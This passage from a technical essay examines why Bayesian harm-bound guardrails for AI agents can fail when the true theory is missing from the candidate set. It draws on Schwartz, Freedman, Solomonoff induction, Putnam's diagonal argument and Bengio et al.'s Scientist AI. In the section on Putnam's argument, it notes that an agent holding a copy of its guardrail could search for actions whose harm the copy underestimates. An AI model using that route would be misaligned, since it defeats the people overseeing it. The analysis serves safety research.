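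How much this matters depends on where the truth comes from. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), the statistician David Freedman called Doob's result completely satisfactory if the truth comes from a random mechanism with known probabilities. If the truth is fixed and the prior is just a convenient way to calculate, the statistician needs to know where the method fails. Guardrail designers are in the second position, because nobody supposes that the laws of physics were drawn at random with probabilities set by the length of their description.

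### Schwartz's condition

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that protects a particular truth. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states it for independent observations. The prior must give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the true theory:

$$P\big(\{\tau : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \parallel \tau) < \epsilon\}\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \epsilon > 0$$

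The theorem also requires statistical tests that distinguish the true theory from all theories outside the neighbourhood where the posterior should concentrate, with error rates that tend to zero. Such tests always exist if the neighbourhood consists of theories that give nearly the right probability to some chosen event, so a designer then only has to worry about the condition on the prior.

The condition works because theories within $\epsilon$ nats of the truth lose less than $\epsilon$ nats of log-likelihood per observation, on average, relative to the truth. If their prior mass is $w$, then after $t$ observations their combined weight, relative to the likelihood of the truth, is still roughly $w e^{-\epsilon t}$ or more. Theories that a test can distinguish from the truth lose weight exponentially at some fixed rate. The condition holds for every $\epsilon$, including values below that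 rate, so the theories near the truth eventually outweigh the distinguishable ones.

The uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads satisfies the condition. If the true chance is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the neighbourhood runs from about 0.782 to 0.817 and has a prior mass of nearly 0.036.

Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn considers observations that fall in an interval of known width but unknown location. If a theory misplaces the interval even slightly, some observations that can occur are impossible under that theory, so its divergence from the true theory is infinite. No prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition here, but the posterior still concentrates around the true location.

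### How the neighbours of the truth can disappear

Freedman proved that if the observations can take only finitely many values, the posterior concentrates on the truth exactly when every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. A neighbourhood here contains the theories whose probabilities are close to the true ones, which is a weaker kind of closeness than KL divergence. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) strengthens this result for a die with any finite number of sides. It shows that if priors spread their mass widely enough, the posteriors concentrate near the observed proportions for every possible sequence of rolls.

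With infinitely many possible values, the result is false. Freedman proved that if the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many values, then for any false distribution there is a prior that gives positive mass to every neighbourhood of the true one, but whose posterior converges to the false one. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes an example in which the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to 3/4.

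Kleijn explains one way this can happen, using a later construction by Freedman in which every theory near the truth rules out some outcome that eventually occurs. A numerical version shows the prior's role.

In this example, a die with infinitely many sides shows the number $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The candidate set contains an infinite list of good theories. Under good theory $m$, the number $m$ never comes up, and the other probabilities are scaled up to compensate. Its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $2^{-m}$, which is about one in a million for $m = 20$. The set also contains one bad theory, which has half of the prior. Under the bad theory, a 1 comes up 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, and every other number comes up half as often as it really does.

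Each good theory is ruled out the first time its missing number appears, so the good theories that remain at any moment are the ones far down the list. After 1,000 rolls, the numbers 1 to 7 have almost certainly appeared. The bad theory's log-likelihood is then about 144 nats below the truth's, while good theory 12, which probably has not been ruled out, fits about as well as the truth does. Theory 12 outweighs the bad theory if its prior is more than $e^{-144}$ times the bad theory's prior. A prior that halves with each step down the list easily meets this requirement, and the posterior concentrates around the truth. But suppose the prior of theory $m$ is proportional to $e^{-m2^m}$. Theory 12 then starts with a prior of about $e^{-49{,}000}$. The good theories with larger priors are ruled out too quickly, those that remain have priors too small to matter, and the posterior of the bad theory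 tends to 1. If the bad theory also understates harm, the guardrail ends up assigning high confidence to an estimate of harm that is too low.

All the good theories have infinite divergence from the truth, so Schwartz's condition fails under both priors. The outcome depends on whether the prior mass of the good theories that the data haven't ruled out shrinks more slowly than the likelihood of the bad theory. Freedman blamed such failures on a prior with a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

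In 1965 he showed that, in a topological sense, failure is the normal case. The pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior converges correctly form a meagre set, which means that countably many sets, each full of gaps at every scale, cover them. Kleijn replies that this proves only that convergence needs a further condition on the prior, and that Schwartz had already found one.

### A respectable prior that fails

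Bayesians told Diaconis and Freedman that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so the two looked at priors that practising Bayesians had suggested.

Diaconis and Freedman's example is estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from noisy measurements. The statistician knows neither the centre nor the distribution of the errors, so she needs a prior for both. She uses a normal distribution for the centre and a symmetrised Dirichlet prior, built around the Cauchy distribution, for the errors. A Dirichlet prior is a standard way to spread probability over all distributions. They prove that for some error distributions her estimate does not converge to the true centre. If the true centre is 0 and the sample is large, her estimate is close to some value $\gamma$ about half the time and close to $-\gamma$ the other half, whereas the ordinary mean or median of the data would be close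 to 0.

The cause is similar to that in the example of the fair coin with two biased theories. In the cases where the method fails, the Dirichlet prior leads the statistician to calculate almost as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution, although her prior covers every other symmetric distribution. The real errors have three peaks, and the Cauchy distribution fits them best when its centre is at $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$. These two centres fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on chance. With a suitable single-peaked error distribution, the estimate converges to the true centre.

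Freedman had a remedy for data that consist of whole numbers. His method breaks a random piece off a stick of length 1 and uses its length as the probability of the number 1, then breaks a random piece off the remainder for the number 2, and so on. Under mild conditions on the breaks, priors built this way lead to the truth, whatever it is. However, Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that mixing such a prior with a single extra theory can destroy this convergence. A designer who gives one more theory positive mass may therefore make a sound prior worse.

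### Belot's charge of pride

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Gordon Belot (2013) objects to what convergence theorems oblige Bayesians to believe. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) In his example, an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. She succeeds if, from some point on, her probability that it is periodic stays at or above one half when it is, and below one half when it isn't.

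Suppose a Bayesian agent is open-minded about whether a sequence of digits is periodic, in the sense that no finite run of digits settles the question for her permanently. Belot constructs a sequence that makes her change her mind endlessly. It follows a periodic sequence until her probability that the sequence is periodic reaches one half, then follows a non-periodic one until that probability falls below one half, and keeps alternating. Belot proves that sequences that do this to her are typical, in the sense that all the others form a meagre set. Agents who are not open-minded also fail on infinitely many sequences.

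Yet every one of these agents assigns probability zero to her own failure. Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods also fail on this problem, but he objects that a Bayesian cannot coherently say "this is the best method I know, but it may mislead me in the long run".

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* replies that the topological notion of size is a poor guide to what an agent should take seriously. In a topologically typical sequence of zeros and ones, the proportion of ones never settles down but keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so anyone who let topology guide her beliefs would need extreme opinions about frequencies before seeing any data. Another proposal is to permit priors that break the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, which lets an agent doubt that her beliefs will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that these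 supposedly modest opinions can converge to certainty in something false. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but not for all problems in more complex classes.

*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) gives the most useful reply for a guardrail. It argues that the worry largely disappears if convergence is about learning from a large but finite number of observations, and a guardrail has to judge each action after finitely many observations anyway. Belot's charge still applies in one respect, because the guardrail's prior probabilities add up to 1 over the candidate set and so give probability zero to the possibility that the set is incomplete. Any allowance for that possibility has to come from outside the posterior.

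### A harm bound for a substitute theory

How long does a harm bound last if the true theory is missing but a good substitute is present? The supermartingale argument can answer this after a small change. The original version followed the true theory's posterior, which is no use if that posterior is always zero. The new version follows the mixture of all the candidates. Write

$$\bar P(z_{1:t}) = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}} P(\tau)\,P_\tau(z_{1:t}), \qquad R_t = \frac{\bar P(z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}$$

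The mixture $\bar P$ is the probability that the system as a whole gives to the data, and is the denominator in Bayes' rule. For a continuous set, an integral replaces the sum. The ratio $R_t$ starts at 1. As in the proof of Lemma 4.1, the true probability cancels from the expected value after the next observation:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t}] = R_t \sum_{z:\,P_{\tau^*}(z \mid z_{1:t})>0} \bar P(z \mid z_{1:t}) \;\le\; R_t$$

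So $R_t$ is a supermartingale when the data come from $\tau^*$. This holds even if $\tau^*$ is not in the candidate set, because $\bar P$ only has to be a probability distribution. By Ville's inequality, $R_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. This means the system as a whole will almost never predict the data much better than the true theory does.

Now take any theory $s$ in the set with prior $w > 0$, and let $L_t$ be the log-likelihood that it has lost to the truth so far:

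$$L_t = \log \frac{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}{P_s(z_{1:t})}$$

Bayes' rule gives the posterior of $s$ as $w P_s(z_{1:t})/\bar P(z_{1:t})$. Dividing top and bottom by the true likelihood turns this into

$$P(s \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{w\,e^{-L_t}}{R_t} \;\ge\; \delta\, w\, e^{-L_t}$$

where the inequality holds at all times at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $s$ is the true theory, $L_t$ is zero and the result is Proposition 4.2 of Bengio and colleagues.

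The theory $s$ is certain to be in the credible set as long as its posterior is at least $\alpha$. The guardrail's estimate is then at least as high as the estimate of $s$, so

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} h_\tau(x) + e_s(x) \qquad \text{while } \delta\, w\, e^{-L_t} \ge \alpha$$

Here $e_s(x)$ is the amount by which the substitute $s$ understates the harm of the action, or zero if it doesn't. Unlike the original bound, this one can be wrong by as much as $e_s(x)$, and it is guaranteed only until $L_t$ exceeds $\ln(\delta w/\alpha)$.

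Suppose the substitute has a prior of 0.01, the designer tolerates a failure probability of 0.05, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-6}$. The limit on the loss is then $\ln 500$, or 6.2 nats. A substitute reaches this limit after about 6,200 observations if it loses 0.001 nats per observation, or about 620 if it loses 0.01. Lowering $\alpha$ to $10^{-12}$ raises the limit to 20 nats and only a little more than triples the time to reach it.

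These times are based on the average rate of loss, but the actual loss varies by chance. If the real coin is fair and the substitute puts the chance of heads at 47.8 per cent, the substitute loses about 0.001 nats per toss on average. After 6,200 tosses the standard deviation of the loss is about 3.5 nats, more than half the limit. A designer who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the loss has never exceeded the limit can count on only about 2,300 tosses. The remaining 5 per cent risk adds to $\delta$.

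The designer does not need to know which theory is the substitute. The event that $R_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ is the same for every $s$, so with probability $1-\delta$ the bound holds for all of them at once, each with its own expiry date and its own error about harm. In the relief valve example, each theory had a prior of 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.01, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is 0.92 nats. The pressure theory doesn't understate the harm, and its average loss is 0.054 nats per day, so the bound is guaranteed to be sound for 17 days. The sensor theory's guarantee lasts 131 days but is nearly useless, because the theory understates the chance of an explosion by 39 percentage points.

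In that example the pressure theory stays in the credible set for about 98 days, longer than the 17 days that the derivation guarantees. The numbers differ because the exit-time formula compared the theory with its one rival, which was also false, whereas the new bound compares it with the truth to allow for any rivals the candidate set might contain. This makes the bound pessimistic, sometimes extremely. For example, if $s$ is the only theory in the set, its posterior is always 1, but the bound on its posterior shrinks towards zero.

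A more serious limitation is that nobody can calculate $L_t$ without knowing the truth. The designer has to argue for some limit on the loss rate, just as she had to guess the prior of the true theory in the original bound. She also needs an argument about $e_s(x)$, which the data may barely constrain for rare or untried actions.

This derivation uses standard ingredients. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (Martin and Hong, 2018) works with the same ratio of the mixture to the truth. It uses prior mass near the truth to show that the ratio is unlikely to be too small at a given sample size, and concludes that the posterior leaves regions far from the truth. The derivation here instead needs a guarantee, covering all times, that the ratio is not too large. For a true theory inside the set, $R_t$ is also the prior divided by the posterior, which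 Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use to build their confidence sets.

### From one substitute to a region

In a continuous set, every possible $s$ has $w = 0$, so the bound is vacuous. Bengio and colleagues note that their proof for independent data also fails for such sets.

We can avoid this problem by treating a whole region of theories as one theory. Let $N$ be a region with prior mass $w > 0$. The prior-weighted average of its members' distributions is also a distribution over sequences of observations. We can use this average as $s$, and its posterior is the posterior of the region. Its loss is at most the average loss of the members, $\bar{L}$, because the average of $e^{-L}$ is at least $e^{-\bar{L}}$ by Jensen's inequality. If all the members are within $\epsilon$ of the truth in KL divergence, and the observations are independent, the expected loss after $t$ observations is at most $\epsilon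 t$.

Schwartz's condition therefore has a new use here, because it guarantees a region of positive prior mass for every $\epsilon > 0$. A smaller region loses less per observation but starts with less prior mass.

The guardrail also needs to change. The designer can divide the continuous set into countably many cells, rank them by posterior probability, and form the credible set from cells instead of single theories. She sets each cell's harm estimate to the highest estimate of any theory in it. If the true theory is in a cell, that cell's estimate cannot be too low, so $e_s(x)$ is zero. The remaining loss comes from averaging the true theory with its neighbours in the cell.

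For smooth sets with few parameters, this loss is small. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.8, the prior is uniform, and one cell covers chances from 0.75 to 0.85. The cell's loss grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so if exactly 80 per cent of the tosses are heads, it is about 1.1 nats after 1,000 tosses and 4.6 nats after a million. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the limit is 8.5 nats, and the guarantee lasts for about 2.5 billion tosses. A single false theory with the same prior of 0.1 and a chance of heads of 0.78 would reach the limit after about 7,100 tosses.

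Grouping theories into cells can make the harm estimates more pessimistic. Theories that predict nearly the same observations can disagree completely about an untried action, and if they share a cell, the guardrail has to use the highest harm estimate among them. Smaller cells that separate these theories give less pessimistic estimates, but each cell has a smaller prior, so $\alpha$ must be smaller too and the credible set may need to hold many more cells.

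### When the loss stays bounded

The guarantee can last indefinitely if $L_t$ always stays below the limit. $L_t$ stays bounded with probability one if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to $s$, meaning that every event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under $s$, including events that concern the entire infinite sequence. The bound may differ from one sequence to another. If absolute continuity fails, $L_t$ has a positive probability of growing without bound.

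This requirement is severe. Suppose a coin is fair and $s$ puts the chance of heads at 49.9 per cent. Then $s$ gives positive probability to every finite run of tosses, but the event that the long-run proportion of heads is exactly one half has probability 1 under the truth and 0 under $s$. The loss is only two millionths of a nat per toss, but it accumulates with every toss, so in the example with a limit of 6.2 nats the guarantee lasts only about three million tosses. The total loss stays bounded only if the errors of $s$ shrink to zero fast enough. It is finite if the error about toss $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but infinite if the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

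In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under absolute continuity, the predictions of $s$ about the entire future merge with those of the truth as data accumulate, meaning that the largest disagreement about the probability of any future event tends to zero. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* uses this theorem in its reply to Belot. On its account, modest investigators are those whose disagreements new evidence can resolve, and a persistent failure to agree can expose an immodest prior.

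For a guardrail, the theorem means that a substitute whose loss stays bounded eventually forecasts recorded harm correctly along the path the agent follows. It does not cover actions the agent never takes or harm the records miss. The cell in the coin example does not meet the theorem's condition, because averaging over a range of chances gives probability zero to the exact long-run proportion of 0.8. The cell's predictions for the next toss converge to the truth, but its loss still grows, though very slowly.

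### Credible intervals of the wrong width

Statisticians often summarise a continuous posterior with a credible interval, a range that contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. A guardrail might use the most dangerous value in this interval as its cautious estimate.

When the true theory is in the set, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to smooth models with finitely many parameters. It shows that, with enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The posterior's width matches how much that estimate varies between samples, so a 95 per cent credible interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. Kleijn extends this to much larger sets of theories by showing how to enlarge credible sets so that they have the right coverage in the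 limit.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that when the true theory is missing, the posterior is still close to a normal distribution centred near the best-fitting theory, but its width can be wrong. For a single parameter, let $V$ be the curvature of the KL divergence at the best fit, and let $J$ be the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood there under the true distribution. After $n$ observations, the posterior has variance $1/(nV)$, while the variance of the estimate across samples is $J/(nV^2)$. These variances are equal if $J = V$, which holds when the best-fitting theory is true.

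In their example, the statistician assumes that the data are normal with variance 1 and wants to learn the mean. Her 95 per cent interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the sample mean. If the real variance is 4, the sample mean has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$, so her interval reaches less than one standard deviation each way and contains the true mean only about 67 per cent of the time. If the real variance is 100, it contains the true mean about 16 per cent of the time. If the real variance is below 1, the interval is wider than it needs to be. More data do not correct the coverage, because the width of the interval and the standard deviation of the sample mean shrink at the same rate.

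Suppose that the danger of an action increases with the mean, and the guardrail uses the top of the interval. The top should fall below the true mean in 2.5 per cent of samples, but with a real variance of 4 it does so in about 16 per cent. The substitute bound helps little here, because even with the correct mean, a normal distribution with variance 1 loses about 0.8 nats per observation to one with variance 4. A guarantee with a limit of 6.2 nats therefore stops applying after about eight observations.

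## Widening the set to every computable theory

A normal distribution with variance 1 is a poor substitute for one with variance 4, but the designer can fix this by adding other variances to the candidate set. She can also add other shapes of distribution, and theories in which each observation depends on earlier ones. At the limit, the set contains every theory a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over such a set in 1964, and his method, Solomonoff induction, is the most direct remedy for a missing theory.

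### A prior over every program

A theory is computable if some program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability the theory gives to any finite sequence of observations. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the set of computable theories is countable, as the harm bounds require. The usual prior gives a theory whose program is $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. Every computable theory then has positive prior mass.

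Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this as completing the Bayesian method, because it settles both which theories to consider and how to weight them. They argue that the computable theories cover essentially any conceivable natural environment.

The system predicts with the mixture $\bar P$ from the previous section, which averages over all the theories. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that the mixture never falls far behind any theory in the set. He measures error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. The mixture is a sum that includes the term $P(\tau)P_\tau(z_{1:t})$, so it is at least as large as that term, and

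$$\log_2 \frac{P_\tau(z_{1:t})}{\bar P(z_{1:t})} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\tau)}$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss minus that of $\tau$. The bound holds for every theory in the set and every sequence of observations, however long. If the true theory's program is 100 bits long, the mixture's total log loss is at most 100 bits more than the true theory's.

This gives some protection to a guardrail that uses the posterior average. Suppose that the true program is 100 bits long, the world is deterministic once the agent has acted, and the record shows every harm. The guardrail allows an action if its average harm estimate is at most 1 per cent. Whenever an allowed action causes harm, the mixture gave what happened a probability of at most 1 per cent, so it loses at least 6.6 bits. It can lose only 100 bits in all, so the guardrail can allow at most 15 harmful actions. If each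 wrongly allowed action instead has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, the same reasoning applied to expected losses permits at most 89 such approvals on average, of which about 27 cause harm.

The designer doesn't have to choose an $\alpha$ for this guarantee, but it limits only the number of mistakes, not how bad they are or how soon they happen. Fifteen ruined batches might be acceptable at a chemical plant, but a single explosion might kill everyone there.

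### The price of a hundred bits

The credible set must contain the true theory from the start, because it is meant to prevent even the first mistake. If the true theory is 100 bits long, its prior is $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. For a failure probability of 0.05, $\alpha$ must be below $4 \times 10^{-32}$, and the set may hold up to about $2.5 \times 10^{31}$ theories.

Alarming theories that predict the observations badly still drop out of this set fairly quickly, so the lasting problem is theories that the data cannot test. A badly predicting theory that has the same prior as the best-fitting theory and does worse by 0.05 nats per observation drops out after about 1,450 observations, compared with 92 when $\alpha$ is 0.01.

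Adding a clause to the true theory's program, stating that one particular untried action causes a disaster, produces a new theory that fits all the data exactly as well. If the clause is $k$ bits long, the odds on the new theory against the true one stay at $2^{-k}$ for ever. Once the true theory has half of the posterior, the credible set includes every such theory with a clause of up to 103 bits. If 40 of those bits are enough to say that the action named next is disastrous, the remaining 63 can name any of about nine quintillion actions, and the guardrail will estimate the chance of harm from each of them at 100 per cent.

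Experience with an action does not rule out harm either, because a clause can also specify a date. A theory in which the relief valve works normally until tomorrow and then explodes fits all of today's records. If tomorrow passes without an explosion, that contradicts the theory, but another theory that predicts an explosion the following day still fits. Other clauses predict disaster if the agent does nothing, so treating inaction as the safe default does not help. The guardrail therefore rejects every option, and the harm bound is true but has no practical use.

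A hundred bits is also an optimistic length for a theory, since it is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. A theory of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, has a prior of about $10^{-301}$.

The length of a theory depends on the programming language too. Supporters of Solomonoff induction cite the invariance theorem, by which switching from one universal language to another changes the length of every shortest description by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that for any one sequence of observations, the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. If a language had the true theory as a built-in command, the program for that theory could be a single bit long. A designer who does not know the true theory can't choose such a language on purpose, and she has no basis for guessing the $P(\tau^*)$ that the condition on $\alpha$ requires.

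The other rules described so far do not solve this. The rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas does not depend on a theory's prior probability, so it would keep theories with exception clauses of every length. The rule of Proposition 3.3, which picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, works better. If the true chance of harm is 1 per cent, a theory that predicts certain harm outweighs the true one only if its exception clause is six bits or shorter. But the proof of that proposition requires each theory to give a different distribution over the observations, and a theory with an exception for an untried action gives the same distribution as the original.

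### Putnam's diagonal argument

A designer who accepts this drawback may still not have the true theory in her set. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's work on a universal inductive logic. He thought a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

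Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose a computable method predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. A program can run the method on the sequence so far, output a digit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less, and repeat this forever. The output is a computable sequence that the method never learns to predict, since its log loss is at least one bit on every digit.

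If the method were a Bayesian mixture that gave this program a prior of $w$, the bound would limit its total loss to $\log_2(1/w)$. It loses at least 1,000 bits over the first 1,000 digits, so $w$ is at most $2^{-1000}$, and because its loss grows without limit, $w$ must be zero. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore gives zero prior probability to some computable theory.

The missing program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own program, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to output the opposite of what the predictor predicts. An AI agent with a copy of its guardrail could do something similar by running the copy on many possible actions and choosing one whose harm the copy underestimates.

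The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's mixture, because the mixture is not computable. No program can list all the computable theories and nothing else, because some programs stop producing probabilities partway through and no general procedure can identify them in advance. Around 1970, Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by including these programs in the set, even though their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The enlarged set contains its own mixture, and a computer can approximate the probability that this mixture gives to any sequence by repeatedly raising a lower estimate.

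But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that no computer can approximate the ratio from below in the same way. The estimates may go up and down before they settle, and nobody can tell from them how close they are to the final value. A guardrail with a deadline must use whatever estimate it has by then. If it follows a computable rule about when to stop, the whole system is computable, and Putnam's argument applies again.

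*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that no computable approximation to Solomonoff's method behaves like the original in the long run. Supporters answer the objection that the method depends on the choice of language by pointing out that all versions of it agree in the limit, and they answer the objection that it is uncomputable by recommending approximations. Neth argues that they cannot use both answers, because the agreement in the limit does not hold for approximations. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's if the designer picks a suitable language and suitable limits on computing time. We therefore cannot infer which theories a guardrail leaves out from its being called an approximation to the universal prior.

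The incomputable ideal also assumes that the true theory is computable. The Church–Turing thesis, often cited in support, originally concerned what a person or machine can calculate by following a procedure. The claim that nature is computable is a separate, physical thesis, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked in 1985 that statisticians can use only what they can compute, but that he knew of no such limit on nature.

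### Reasoners inside the world they model

Two learners who model each other can run into a similar problem even if neither tries to mislead the other. Suppose two people play a game repeatedly. Each assumes that the other picks each move with some fixed probability, estimates those probabilities from past play, and plays the best reply. But both keep changing their play as they learn, so each has given the other's real strategy a prior probability of zero by assuming that the probabilities are fixed.

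In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players whose beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to what the other players will do. Such players learn to predict one another. It is hard to find a rich set of strategies that also contains the best reply of a player who is uncertain over that same set. A set with a single equilibrium strategy for each player meets this condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. The set of all computable strategies does not work in general, because a player who considers all of them has to reason with an incomputable mixture, so her best reply may not be computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) recounts that Kalai and Lehrer gave a simple example from the prisoner's dilemma, and that several impossibility results followed.

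*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a richer set by giving every program access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above some value. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals that value, in which case it may answer at random. Because of this exception, Putnam's trick no longer leads to a contradiction. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

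With such an oracle, the best policy for a Bayesian agent belongs to the same class as the environments the agent considers, so its candidate set includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself. The 2025 paper, which extends this work, says that the original did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the 2025 paper's solution is limit-computable, so a computer could approach the right answers by endless revision, without knowing when it had reached them.

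Games are a special case of what Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call embedded agency, where a reasoner is part of the world it models. A guardrail runs on a computer, people react to its decisions, and the agent it checks may learn to anticipate it, so the true theory of the world has to cover the guardrail as well. That theory can be short, since short laws can govern a large world, but it may be impossible to evaluate in time. To predict an action's consequences, the guardrail might have to simulate its own future calculations along with everything else, and finish before the events occur. The true theory can then have a positive prior and still be of no practical use to the guardrail.

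Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, address this by having an agent predict its own actions as well as its observations, so it is uncertain about itself in the same way as about the rest of the world. They show that idealised agents starting from a Solomonoff prior can form consistent predictions of one another. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't exclude the true theory from the set, but it remains open how a real guardrail with limited computing power could include it.

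### None of the above

If no usable list is complete, the designer could add a "none of the above" entry, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, and give it some prior probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, define the catch-all as the set of all probability functions that no known theory produces.

The example of a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella shows why the set of theories needs widening. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive, which is 3.2 million times as probable for the careless kitchen as for the careful one, so ordinary Bayesian updating makes her almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are very unlikely in either case, and she begins to suspect that her test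 strips are contaminated. She hadn't thought of that possibility beforehand, so its probability was zero. If she had given it a prior of 1 per cent and split the rest equally between the other two theories, its posterior would now be 98 per cent.

She could not have learned this from a catch-all with a prior of 1 per cent. To update that prior, she needs the catch-all's likelihood, which is the probability of five positives given that none of her theories is true. Some theories in the catch-all make five positives certain, some treat each test as a coin flip, and others make five positives impossible. The likelihood is an average over all these theories, with weights that nobody has specified. The posterior of the catch-all is 98 per cent if the likelihood is 1, 66 per cent if it is one in 32, as for coin flips, and zero if it is zero.

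The probability of harm under the catch-all is just as indefinite, because for any action the catch-all contains theories under which harm is certain and theories under which it is impossible. A guardrail that kept the catch-all in its credible set and used the highest estimate of harm would reject every action, whatever the data. If the designer leaves the catch-all out, she has only her original list of theories.

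In 1970, Abner Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways to do this. In one, the catch-all's prior and likelihood remain in the formulas as symbols without values. In the other, every probability is conditional on the theories stated so far, and the catch-all drops out of the calculation. When somebody proposes a new theory, it receives some probability and the older theories keep their odds relative to one another. This describes scientific practice well, but neither version produces a harm estimate before the new theory appears.

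The posterior may fail to converge on the true theory even after someone adds it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove this for all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism. Convergence can fail when false theories are added without end, each made to fit the data already observed. Each false theory can lower the true theory's probability before its own predictions fail, and by then another has been added.

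Their remedy sets a new theory's likelihood on past observations equal to the probability the agent gave them, so the theory gets no credit for old data. A separate condition limits the priors of new theories. Convergence then holds, but the agent learns more slowly. The inspector's theory about the strips would start at 1 per cent despite the five positive dishes, and three more positives would raise it to about 56 per cent. This delay matters for a guardrail if the new theory is the one that predicts the danger.

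### A universal prior in the Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is the fullest current attempt to use a prior this wide for safety. Bengio and colleagues start from a countable collection of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each true or false. Their theories are causal models, which are programs that specify, for each statement, which other statements directly affect it and how they determine its truth, with some random noise.

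Their Definition 3.8 requires the prior to give every causal model in the class a positive probability. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it yields the true distribution, and Requirement 3.11 says that the class must contain at least one correct model. Together these restore the assumption behind the harm bounds, that a correct theory has positive prior probability. The true distribution also governs which statements enter the dataset, so a correct model must be right about both the world and how the data were collected.

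Remark 3.12 defends the requirement on the grounds that programs can be of any length and, by the Church–Turing thesis, can express every known scientific model. But known scientific models are approximations, so being able to express them all does not guarantee that the exact truth is also a program. That guarantee would require the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is a claim about nature. The remark also mentions a prior that falls exponentially with program length. Under such a prior, even a correct model in the class may have far too little prior probability for a useful credible set.

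The paper deals with embeddedness by representing each probability the system releases as a variable in the model. The trained system, called the Predictor, treats this variable as if it were set from outside, so it can estimate what would follow from releasing a forecast of 30 per cent without having to predict its own output. Some forecasts change what they describe, as when a published price forecast moves the market, so the surrounding software looks for a value that the Predictor would still forecast once that value was released. There may be several such values, or none.

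This makes the target of training well defined, but Putnam's argument still applies to the Predictor. The ideal posterior can give weight to every computable world because nobody has to compute it. The Predictor and its training are computable, so there is always some computable world they fail to learn.

### Safety relative to the posterior

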